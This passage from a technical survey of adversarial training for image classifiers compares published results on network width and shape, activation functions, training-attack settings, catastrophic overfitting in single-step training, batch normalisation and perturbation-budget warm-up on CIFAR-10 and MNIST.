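The best λ rose with width. Tuning λ gained 1.3 points at width 1 and 5.7 points at width 10. The widest network did best at the largest λ tried and beat the width-5 network only at that value. An even larger λ might have helped it more.

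With TRADES, wider networks also did best with a larger penalty weight. Researchers tuned the usual weight of 6 on ResNet-18 and then reused it for much wider networks. At width 5, robust accuracy rose from 54.5% with a weight of 6 to 55.6% with a weight of 12. At width 10, it rose from 54.2% with a weight of 6 to 56.4% with a weight of 18. At width 1, tuning the weight gained only 0.2 points.

Tuning the penalty weight λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues also proposed tuning it on a very narrow network and recording the ratio between the clean loss and the penalty term at the end of training. While training the wide network, they then adjusted λ continually to keep the ratio near that value. This gave 56.5% at width 10 and took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for trying six penalty weights in turn. Under AutoAttack, the resulting WRN-34-10 reached 54.7%, and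 Pang and colleagues reached 54.6% with TRADES by increasing the weight decay.

To explain the lower stability, Wu and colleagues derived an upper limit on how steeply the loss of a fully connected network can change with the image. The limit grows with the square root of the width, so making the network four times as wide doubles it. A higher limit does not prove that the loss becomes steeper, and the derivation assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. But the gradients they measured during training on CIFAR-10 were also generally larger in wider networks.

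Widening an already wide network has a small and uncertain benefit. In Wu's experiments with λ at 1, increasing the width from 5 to 10 lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points. In Pang's, increasing it from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the weight decay. For Pang's retrained TRADES networks, the effect of the same doubling ranged from a loss of almost one point to a gain of 0.6. Larger networks may benefit more when there is extra training data, which a later section covers.

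### Where to put depth and width

A WRN-34 has three stages of five residual blocks. The 15 blocks have two convolutional layers each, and four other layers bring the total to 34. The second and third stages each halve the resolution and double the number of filters, so the last stage holds most of the weights.

Huang and colleagues varied the depth of a network's three stages separately. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage and trained all 125 combinations with PGD on CIFAR-10. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million weights, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by about six points. The standard network, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third, and half as many weights as the standard network.

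The top five networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Width had a similar effect. Reducing the width of the last stage from 10 to 4 removed more than 60% of the network's weights and raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 54%.

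A network without the last stage was about two points less robust than the standard one, and combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain. The researchers therefore kept the widths 10, 10 and 4 and scaled all three together.

| Widths of the three stages | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
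| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The second network in the table was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, though it has only a tenth as many weights. Making it 16 times larger raised robust accuracy by only 1.3 points. A small network with well-chosen proportions can therefore get most of the robustness of a much larger one with a fraction of the training compute.

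Reshaping a network improves robust accuracy less under AutoAttack than under the weaker 20-step PGD attack. Huang and colleagues compared the largest network in the table with WRN-34-12, which has nearly as many weights. The reshaped network's robust accuracy was 2.3 points higher under 20-step PGD but only 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain was 0.8 points for VGG-11, 0.2 points for DenseNet-121, and 1.6 points for the wide network trained with TRADES. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which Huang and colleagues chose using the same PGD attack they used to compare architectures.

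Which of the 125 networks in the search was best is also uncertain, because choosing by test accuracy favours lucky runs and the top few may have been nearly equal. The advantage of a small last stage is better supported, since it appeared throughout the top five and again when only one stage changed.

Two later searches also favored networks with fewer blocks in the last stage. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compares 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10. The best networks had stage depths in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and width multipliers, relative to the base network, in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. *RobArch* (2023) reports a similar result for ResNet-50, whose four stages normally have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The best arrangement was 5, 8, 13 and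 1, and adding a fifth or sixth stage made the network less robust.

It is less clear why the last stage should be small. Huang and colleagues derived a limit, which rises with width and depth, on how much a network's output can change with its input. That limit alone would suggest that the smallest network should be the most robust, but the smallest one in the table had the lowest robust accuracy because it misclassified too many clean images. In their measurements, narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive to changes in the image, but not the network as a whole. In the reshaped network, the narrower last stage offset the added sensitivity of the wider early stages. They suggested that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output, but they did not test this separately.

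These searches all concern convolutional networks, so they give little guidance on transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The findings about shape have had little visible effect on the 2026 recipes in the previous section, which still use ResNets and WideResNets in their standard proportions.

### ReLU and smooth activation functions

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Several other activation functions round off that corner:

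- Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), which stays positive and approaches ReLU far from zero.
- SiLU is x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.
- GELU has a shape similar to SiLU.

Smooth activation functions may improve robustness because PGD training uses gradients both to find the adversarial image and to update the weights. At a corner in the activation function, a tiny change in the input can change the gradient abruptly, which makes it less useful for both steps. Xie and colleagues reported in 2020 that smooth functions improved robustness on ImageNet, and Pang and colleagues tested whether they also did so on CIFAR-10.

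On ResNet-18, Softplus reached 54.3% accuracy under PGD-10 and ReLU reached 53.6%, with almost the same clean accuracy. GELU is also smooth but reached only 52.2%, so smoothness alone is not enough to beat ReLU. Pang and colleagues noticed that functions that return negative values tended to do worse, including ELU at 52.1% and tanh at 49.1%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they trained ELU, tanh and two related functions with a tenth of the usual weight decay after finding that the usual value worked much worse for these functions.

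The advantage of Softplus was smaller and less consistent in WideResNets.

| Network and method | ReLU, AutoAttack | Softplus, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, PGD training | 52.19% | 52.70% |
| WRN-34-20, PGD training | 53.26% | 53.64% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.80% | 53.88% |
| WRN-34-20, TRADES | 54.39% | 54.21% |

Under PGD-10, the test used for ResNet-18, Softplus lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained WRN-34-10 by 0.2 points and raised that of WRN-34-20 by 0.3. Pang and colleagues concluded that smooth functions help most when a network has too little capacity. Wide networks may benefit less from smooth units because they can approximate a smooth curve by adding up many ReLU units whose corners lie in different places, but Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation. The differences are no larger than those between repeated runs in some of Wu's experiments, so even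 the 0.7-point gain on ResNet-18 needs repeated runs to confirm it.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared ReLU with ten other functions on a modified ResNet-18 and judged ReLU the best overall. Their results depend heavily on the learning rate schedule. With a fixed rate, robust accuracy was 68.0% for ReLU, 49.7% for Softplus and 38.9% for SiLU. When the rate fell during training, Softplus was highest at 58.9%, compared with 50.7% for ReLU and 45.5% for SiLU. They measured these accuracies only under FGSM and added random noise to the test images, which can disrupt the attack, so the figures are weak evidence for preferring any of these functions.

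## The attack used during training

The training attack determines which altered images the network learns from. Its main settings are the perturbation budget, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. The attack can run for all its steps or stop early, and batch normalisation can be in training or evaluation mode while the attack runs.

### The perturbation budget

Researchers usually train at the budget they will test with, which on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Ding and colleagues trained WRN-28-4 networks at a range of fixed budgets and tested each one at several others. They attacked every network ten times with 100-step PGD, also tested it on images made to fool 31 other models, and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

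| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Tested at 4/255 | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 12/255 | Tested at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.4% | 66.3% | 33.5% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| 12/255 | 77.9% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| 20/255 | 61.1% | 51.7% | 43.1% | 33.7% | 24.6% |

Doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and leaves robust accuracy at 8/255 about the same. Robust accuracy improves only at larger test budgets, by seven points at 12/255 and ten at 16/255. Training at a fixed budget of 24/255 or more fails altogether (see the next section).

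In every column, the best training budget is larger than the test budget. For the usual test at 8/255, training at 12/255 raises robust accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.3 points. The gain in robust accuracy is uncertain because the table has only one run per budget. When Ding and colleagues repeated their own method with a second random seed, robust accuracy at 8/255 changed by as much as 1.2 points.

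They explain the drawback of a large budget in terms of an image's margin, the distance from the image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies. They proved that if the budget is smaller than the margin, an update that lowers the worst loss within the budget raises a lower bound on the margin. If the budget is larger than the margin, the update raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. A large fixed budget can therefore fail to help the images that are already closest to being misclassified.

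Measurements during training fit this account. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 training images while training with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under their own method, which sets each image's budget to its current margin. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets, one network trained with their method had 84.4% clean accuracy, 47.2% at 8/255 and 18.9% at 16/255. Its accuracy at 16/255 was 6.6 points higher than that of a network trained with a fixed budget of 8/255, while its clean accuracy was less than a point lower.

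Accuracy on MNIST drops more sharply when the training budget is too small. A network trained at 0.2 scored 92.1% when tested at 0.2 but 0.8% at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 scored 91.8% at 0.3 but 0.2% at 0.4. Mądry's MNIST network had learned thresholds on pixel brightness, which would produce such a drop because they block changes up to a certain size but not larger ones. Training at 0.4 raised accuracy at 0.4 to 77.5% but lowered accuracy at 0.3 by five points and clean accuracy by two.

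Rounding the CIFAR-10 budget from 8/255 to 0.031, as some papers do, makes it about 1% smaller and has little effect on robust accuracy. Ding's network trained at 8/255 loses about five points of accuracy for each 1/255 added to the attack budget between 4/255 and 8/255, so the rounding should change accuracy by about half a point. Pang and colleagues trained and tested seven versions of TRADES at both values. Under AutoAttack, accuracy at 0.031 ranged from 0.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher than at 8/255.

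### Step size and number of steps

Ding's rule sets the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. For ten steps at a budget of 8/255, this gives 2/255, and most of the 2026 recipes use this attack. The ten steps can move a pixel by a total of 20 colour values, four more than it needs to cross its whole allowed range, so the attack can take one step in the wrong direction and another to undo it.

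When the steps add up to less than 2ε, the random start determines which pixels cannot reach the edge that would raise the loss most. A pixel's starting distance from that edge is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε, so the share of starting points too far away is 1 − T/(2ε), where T is the total length of the steps.

| Training attack | Total travel | Width of range | Starts too far from the edge |
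|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST: 40 steps of 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Ding, MNIST at ε = 0.3: 40 steps of 0.01875 | 0.75 | 0.6 | none |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10: 7 steps of 2/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 | 12.5% |
| Crawford, CIFAR-10: 7 steps of 1.6/255 | 11.2/255 | 16/255 | 30% |
| Ding, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255: 10 steps of 2/255 | 20/255 | 16/255 | none |

The figure of 33% overstates the problem on MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, and a black pixel cannot get darker, so its range runs only from 0 to 0.3. Mądry's total of 0.4 is enough to cross it. Only grey pixels, with values between 0.1 and 0.9, have a range wider than 0.4.

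The argument for the step-size rule is geometric. Neither Ding nor Mądry changed only the step size and measured the trained network's robust accuracy, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown.

Going from seven steps to ten raises the number of forward and backward passes per batch from eight to eleven, or by 38%. Extra steps probably bring diminishing returns, since Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of attack steps on both datasets. They compared training with one step against training with many, but not seven steps against ten.

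### Attacks that stop early

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that stops the attack on an image soon after the network misclassifies it. The number of further steps allowed, called the tolerance, rises by one at each of two chosen epochs, so the attack gets stronger during training. Pang and colleagues tested this method on ResNet-18 with three choices of the two epochs.

| Epochs at which the tolerance rises | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
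|---|---|---|---|
| None (full ten-step attack) | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

Stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy by three to four points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two to two and a half points. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, so a paper that tested only with PGD-10 could report almost no loss of robustness. Training with a smaller perturbation budget would also raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The effects are probably similar because an attack that stops early leaves the image only just across the decision boundary.

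### Training with a single step

FGSM takes a single step, so training with it needs only two passes per batch, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues found it a reasonable choice for small perturbation budgets, where the loss changes almost linearly within the allowed range and FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. At larger budgets, the network fits the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and has no robustness to PGD.

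In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts it with robust overfitting, a gradual decline that also affects training with many attack steps. A later section covers robust overfitting.

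*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* follows the collapse in detail, using a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. It came at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs with different seeds. In one of these runs, checkpoints taken 100 batches apart gave the following changes:

- Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%.
- Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

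Soon afterwards, a three-step PGD attack gave a robust accuracy of 86%, so a weak test would not have revealed the collapse. The only warning was a decline in the cosine over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, less than one epoch, so someone who checks the network once per epoch would not see it.

### Why the collapse happens

One explanation is that the network learns to lower the loss near the points that a fixed step reaches and leaves the space in between unprotected. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) bases this interpretation on tests of a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes. The network had been trained at 8/255 and classified most images correctly at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller step was in the same direction.

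*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* offers a different explanation, based on comparing the current weights with a running average of past weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness under PGD-10. Because the loss changes so little along this line, ordinary updates do almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average.

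*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the image. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that the collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that help it recognise more than one class. These accounts are compatible because they describe the perturbation, the weights and the learned features of the same failing network.

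In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that FGSM training could avoid the collapse by first adding uniform noise of up to ε to each image. Their attack, FGSM-RS, then takes a step of 10/255 and clips the total change to ε. At ε = 8/255, it changes each pixel by an average of 6.9 colour values, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the method's success to this smaller average change.

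N-FGSM, a later method, adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and does not clip the result to the budget. Its average change is ten colour values, yet it still avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues argue that variety in the size of the change matters more than a small average. A random start therefore has a different role here than in training with many steps, where Mądry found that attacks from different starts reached similar losses.

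### How sensitive the remedies are

*FastAT Benchmark* trained about 20 methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18 and schedule, three times each. The table shows some of the results under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Method | Main feature | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | several attack steps | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 7,027 s |
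| NuAT | penalty on differences between clean and attacked outputs | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | removal of label information | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 2,605 s |
| N-FGSM | large random start, no clipping to the budget | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 1,941 s |
| FGSM-RS | random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | none | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | penalty on a curved loss | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 2,943 s |

The best single-step methods came within half a point of PGD with weight averaging and took about 40% as long. PGD without averaging reached 44.3%, but the averaged version is the fair comparison because the single-step methods all used averaging. Plain FGSM avoided a score near zero, probably because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, which would come from before its accuracy collapsed.

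Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce ELLE's result. ELLE's standard deviation under PGD with 50 steps was only 8.8 points, so even this long attack seems to have missed most of the failure. A single run of such a method could produce either a good result or a useless network.

Some remedies depend on settings that do not transfer to other datasets. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaged weights scored 26.9%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a method with a similar penalty. A penalty weight of 4 worked on CIFAR-10 when training did not collapse, but gave 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Lowering the weight to 1.25 and retuning a second penalty raised this to 27.2%.

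On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs with that method still collapsed. The proposed remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than a set threshold below its best value. This drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs and was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of each collapse. With a threshold of 8 points, one run finished at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.9%.

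With the threshold at 8, none of four runs collapsed, but by the paper's calculation, this result is consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. Adding extra measurements during training altered the random numbers and so changed which runs collapsed.

Teymourian and colleagues tested how well remedies transfer by keeping each method's published settings and changing the data. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, N-FGSM and AAER both fell to 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the researchers' own method, SORA, reached 35.5%. A search for better settings for the older methods found either none that worked on PathMNIST or settings that did much worse on other data such as CIFAR-10.

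SORA adapts the step size during training. It compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it and keeps a running score v, which is 1 when the two match. The largest allowed step is then

α = 0.02 / (1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε

and each pixel takes a random step between 0 and α. At a budget of 8/255, the step starts to shrink when v falls below about 0.68. On PathMNIST the step size kept changing, and without this adjustment accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at the maximum for almost the whole of training. CIFAR-10 therefore seems to be an easy test of whether a method prevents the collapse, and good results there say little about harder data.

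### Batch normalisation during the attack

Batch normalisation must be in training mode when the network updates its weights, but the attack can run in either training or evaluation mode. Evaluation mode uses the stored averages without changing them, while training mode updates them. Pang and colleagues compared the two modes for the attack on six networks. The table shows the change in points from switching the attack to evaluation mode.

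| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.96 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| SENet-18 | +1.91 | −0.11 | +0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.95 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| GoogleNet | +1.29 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| DPN26 | +0.89 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |

With evaluation mode, clean accuracy rose by about one to two points in every network, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed by no more than 0.34 points in either direction, so Pang and colleagues recommend it.

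They suggest that running the attack in training mode makes the stored batch-normalization averages less precise. With ten attack steps, each batch takes eleven forward passes, and the first ten process images that the attack has not finished altering. In training mode, all eleven passes update the averages that the network later uses at test time. If the attack runs in evaluation mode, only the pass on the finished images updates them. These averages can strongly affect accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a network with averaged weights scored no better than chance until its batch statistics were recomputed from 4,096 training images.

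Blurring may not be the whole explanation. In Pang's experiments with single-step training, where only half the passes belong to the attack, evaluation mode still raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4 points. Another possible reason is that the weight update runs the network in training mode. An attack computed in evaluation mode targets a slightly different network, so it may lose some strength when the batch statistics change.

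## Raising the perturbation budget gradually

Training on CIFAR-10 at a fixed perturbation budget of 24/255 or more produces a network that assigns almost every image to the same class. One remedy is budget warm-up, which starts training with a small or zero budget and raises it to the target over some number of epochs. Warm-up needs no extra attack steps, so it adds no computation to training.

### Linear and cosine schedules

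Liu and colleagues used two formulas for the budget. With d for the current epoch and D for the length of the schedule in epochs, they are:

linear: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

cosine: ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · ½(1 − cos(πd/D))

They then clip the result to between zero and the target budget. The maximum ε_max therefore controls how steeply the budget rises, and setting it above the target makes the budget level off before the schedule ends.

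On MNIST they trained for 100 epochs with a target of 0.4 and a minimum of zero. Their linear schedule had a maximum of 0.8, so it reached the target at epoch 50, when 0.8 × d/100 = 0.4. Their cosine schedule had a maximum of 0.6, so it reached the target at about epoch 61, when 0.3 × (1 − cos(πd/100)) = 0.4.

| Epoch | Linear budget | Cosine budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
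| 40 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 61 and later | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On CIFAR-10, both schedules had a maximum of 16/255 and a target of 8/255, so they reached the target at epoch 100 of 200.

Other researchers use shorter schedules. Ding and colleagues raised the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs, about a third of their CIFAR-10 run, and Pang and colleagues did so over 10, 15 or 20 epochs out of 110. Warm-up is also common in certified training, which computes a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for that loss with an attack. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes a schedule that holds the budget at zero for several epochs, then raises it exponentially for the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that.

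### When the budget exceeds an image's margin

Ding and colleagues proved that an update raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is below that margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is above it. Their proof uses the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The network classifies the image correctly when this difference is negative, and the margin is the smallest change to the image that raises the difference to zero.

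Suppose the largest gap within the budget is ρ, and a training update lowers it. The smallest change that raises the gap to ρ is then at least as large as it was before the update. The margin is the smallest change that raises the gap to zero. If the budget is above the margin, ρ is zero or positive, so the gap reaches zero no later than it reaches ρ. The margin may therefore shrink even though the change needed to reach ρ does not.

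Lowering the worst gap at a large budget can shrink the margin. Suppose that a change of size s, on the scale from 0 to 255, produces a gap of s − 2, so the margin is 2. With a budget of 8, the worst gap is 6. An update that turns the formula into 0.5s − 0.5 lowers the worst gap to 3.5 but halves the margin, because the network now makes a mistake at s = 1. The change needed to reach a gap of 6 grows from 8 to 13. With a budget of 2, the same update would raise the worst gap from 0 to 0.5, so training to lower the worst gap would not favor it.

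Ding found that most margins on CIFAR-10 were near zero at the start of training. A large fixed budget therefore exceeds almost every margin at first, while a budget that grows from zero is more likely to stay below the margins as they grow.

The theorem does not give a budget at which training should fail. A budget of 8/255 probably also exceeds most margins at the start, yet training at a fixed 8/255 works well. The theorem also assumes that an update lowers the worst loss on a given image, but a real update lowers the average over a batch. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Ding and colleagues have only an approximate version, which covers budgets up to a slightly smaller margin.

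### How a large budget changes the gradients

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the gradients that update the weights. They say these gradients are small early in training, as described earlier, and can change abruptly late in training.

Their Proposition 2 assumes that, for any fixed attack image, the loss changes at a limited rate as the weights change. It also assumes that the gradient with respect to the weights changes at a limited rate, both as the weights change (at most L_θθ) and as the image changes (at most L_θx). For any two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, the gradients of the adversarial loss then satisfy

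‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

As the two weight settings approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks to zero but the second may not, because the worst altered images may still lie on opposite sides of the allowed range, up to 2ε apart. The gradient can therefore jump, and the largest possible jump grows in proportion to the budget.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0 the slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right.

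| Budget | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

With the smaller budget, both slopes are positive, so gradient descent continues past zero to negative weights, where the loss is lower. With the larger budget, the slopes have opposite signs and the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. The gradient does not shrink to zero near that point, so fixed-size updates keep overshooting it.

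Their Theorem 2 extends the argument to training by gradient descent with a constant learning rate. For γ ≥ 2, it limits how often the gradient can exceed γεL_θx. The paper gives the limit as 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), but the last steps of its proof lead to the weaker 4/(γ − 2)². Under either limit, a larger budget allows larger gradients to persist.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this account. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero in training without an attack and was larger at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues also moved the trained weights a short way in two opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two resulting networks. The attacks were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but differed sharply when they moved along the direction in which the loss curves most.

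Liu and colleagues used ReLU networks in their experiments, but the assumptions behind Proposition 2 do not hold for these networks because the slope of ReLU jumps. Their version of the proposition for ReLU networks adds constants for those jumps and keeps the term that grows with the perturbation budget.

Related work has found similar patterns. In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020), attacks on a CIFAR-10 network changed more during training at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 than at 0.5. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) studies training with perturbed weights instead of perturbed images. Its gradients were also smallest in the early epochs. Raising the perturbation from zero gave better accuracy than keeping it constant, and the gain was larger for stronger perturbations.

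### Results at large budgets

The cleanest evidence on budget size comes from Ding and colleagues, who trained the same CIFAR-10 network at eight budgets, with and without the 50-epoch linear warm-up. The table gives the accuracy with warm-up and, in brackets, the change in points from training at a fixed budget.

| Target budget | Clean accuracy with warm-up | Robust accuracy at 8/255 with warm-up |
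|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.9% (−0.6) | 31.9% (−1.6) |
| 8/255 | 85.6% (+0.5) | 46.2% (−0.3) |
| 12/255 | 79.4% (+1.5) | 48.1% (−0.1) |
| 16/255 | 70.7% (+1.8) | 47.0% (+0.9) |
| 20/255 | 65.8% (+4.8) | 44.4% (+1.3) |
| 24/255 | 58.4% (+47.5) | 41.1% (+30.8) |
| 28/255 | 50.1% (+40.1) | 34.6% (+24.6) |
| 32/255 | 38.8% (+28.8) | 25.0% (+15.0) |

Warm-up makes little difference to robust accuracy at training budgets up to 20/255. At 24/255, the network learns only with warm-up, and even then it is not robust at that budget. Under attack at 24/255, it classified 9.7% of images correctly, about the same as a network that always predicts the same class.

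The network trained with a gradually raised budget is also not clearly better than one trained at a smaller fixed budget. Ding's network trained at a fixed 20/255 was more robust at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and the two were within 0.1 percentage points of each other at 20/255. Someone whose CIFAR-10 training collapses at 24/255 could therefore lower the budget to 20/255 and lose almost no robust accuracy.

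Warm-up is more useful on MNIST. At a fixed training budget of 0.45, Ding's network assigned every image to the same class and had an accuracy of 11.35%. With warm-up, it reached 98.9% clean accuracy and 87.3% robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.4, almost ten points more than the network trained at a fixed 0.4. At a training budget of 0.4, warm-up raised robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.3 from 86.5% to 93.0%. At the usual training budget of 0.3, it lowered robust accuracy at the same test budget by 1.7 points.

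Some of the apparent gain at large MNIST budgets comes from gradient masking. The network trained with warm-up to a budget of 0.4 had 89.9% accuracy under direct PGD attacks at a test budget of 0.4, but 79.0% when the attacks also included images made to fool other networks. With those images included, warm-up improved accuracy at that budget by 1.5 points, compared with 4.9 points under direct attacks alone.

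In the MNIST experiments by Liu and colleagues at a budget of 0.4, either the cosine or the linear schedule raised accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack from about 80% to 83%, a gain several times the variation between runs. Under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the gains were within that variation, at 0.8 points with the cosine schedule and 1.3 with the linear one. Warm-up also widened the range of usable learning rates by speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones, which fits the argument that a large budget makes gradients erratic. The same schedules made it possible to train the very narrow LeNets discussed earlier.

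The largest fixed budget that works for MNIST training depends on the other training settings. In Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, fixed-budget training failed above about 0.35, and changing the network, optimiser or learning rate did not help much. But Ding's and Liu's networks both trained successfully at a fixed 0.4, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of Shaeiri's default.

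Shaeiri and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they trained at 0.3 and then continued from those weights for five epochs at 0.4. In the second, they raised the budget from zero by 0.01 per epoch. The first gave 90% accuracy at 0.4 and the second gave 91%, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. These figures were measured with PGD, so they are probably too high. Liu's networks scored about as well under PGD at this budget, but about eight to ten points lower under the Square attack.

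At a budget of 0.5, no classifier can be robust, because an attacker can turn every image the same grey. Their network still scored 80% under the PGD attack used in training. A PGD attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and one that used the full gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Raising the budget gradually can therefore lower the training loss even at a budget where robustness is impossible, because the network learns to defeat the specific attack used in training.

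On CIFAR-10, five epochs of further training at 16/255, starting from weights trained at 8/255, gave 32% accuracy at 16/255. Shaeiri and colleagues had less success with several gradual schedules, both linear and exponential, which produced networks that either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Ding and colleagues' linear schedule did work at 16/255 and above. Unlike Shaeiri and colleagues, they used held-out images to choose a checkpoint, which would limit the damage from overfitting.

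Training a network on clean images and then switching straight to a large budget does not seem to work. Shaeiri and colleagues found weights from clean training to be an ineffective starting point. In *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, 50 epochs of clean training beforehand could make adversarial training volatile at an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The intermediate budgets therefore seem to matter, not only the easy start. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) accordingly makes a smaller change, raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 late in training.

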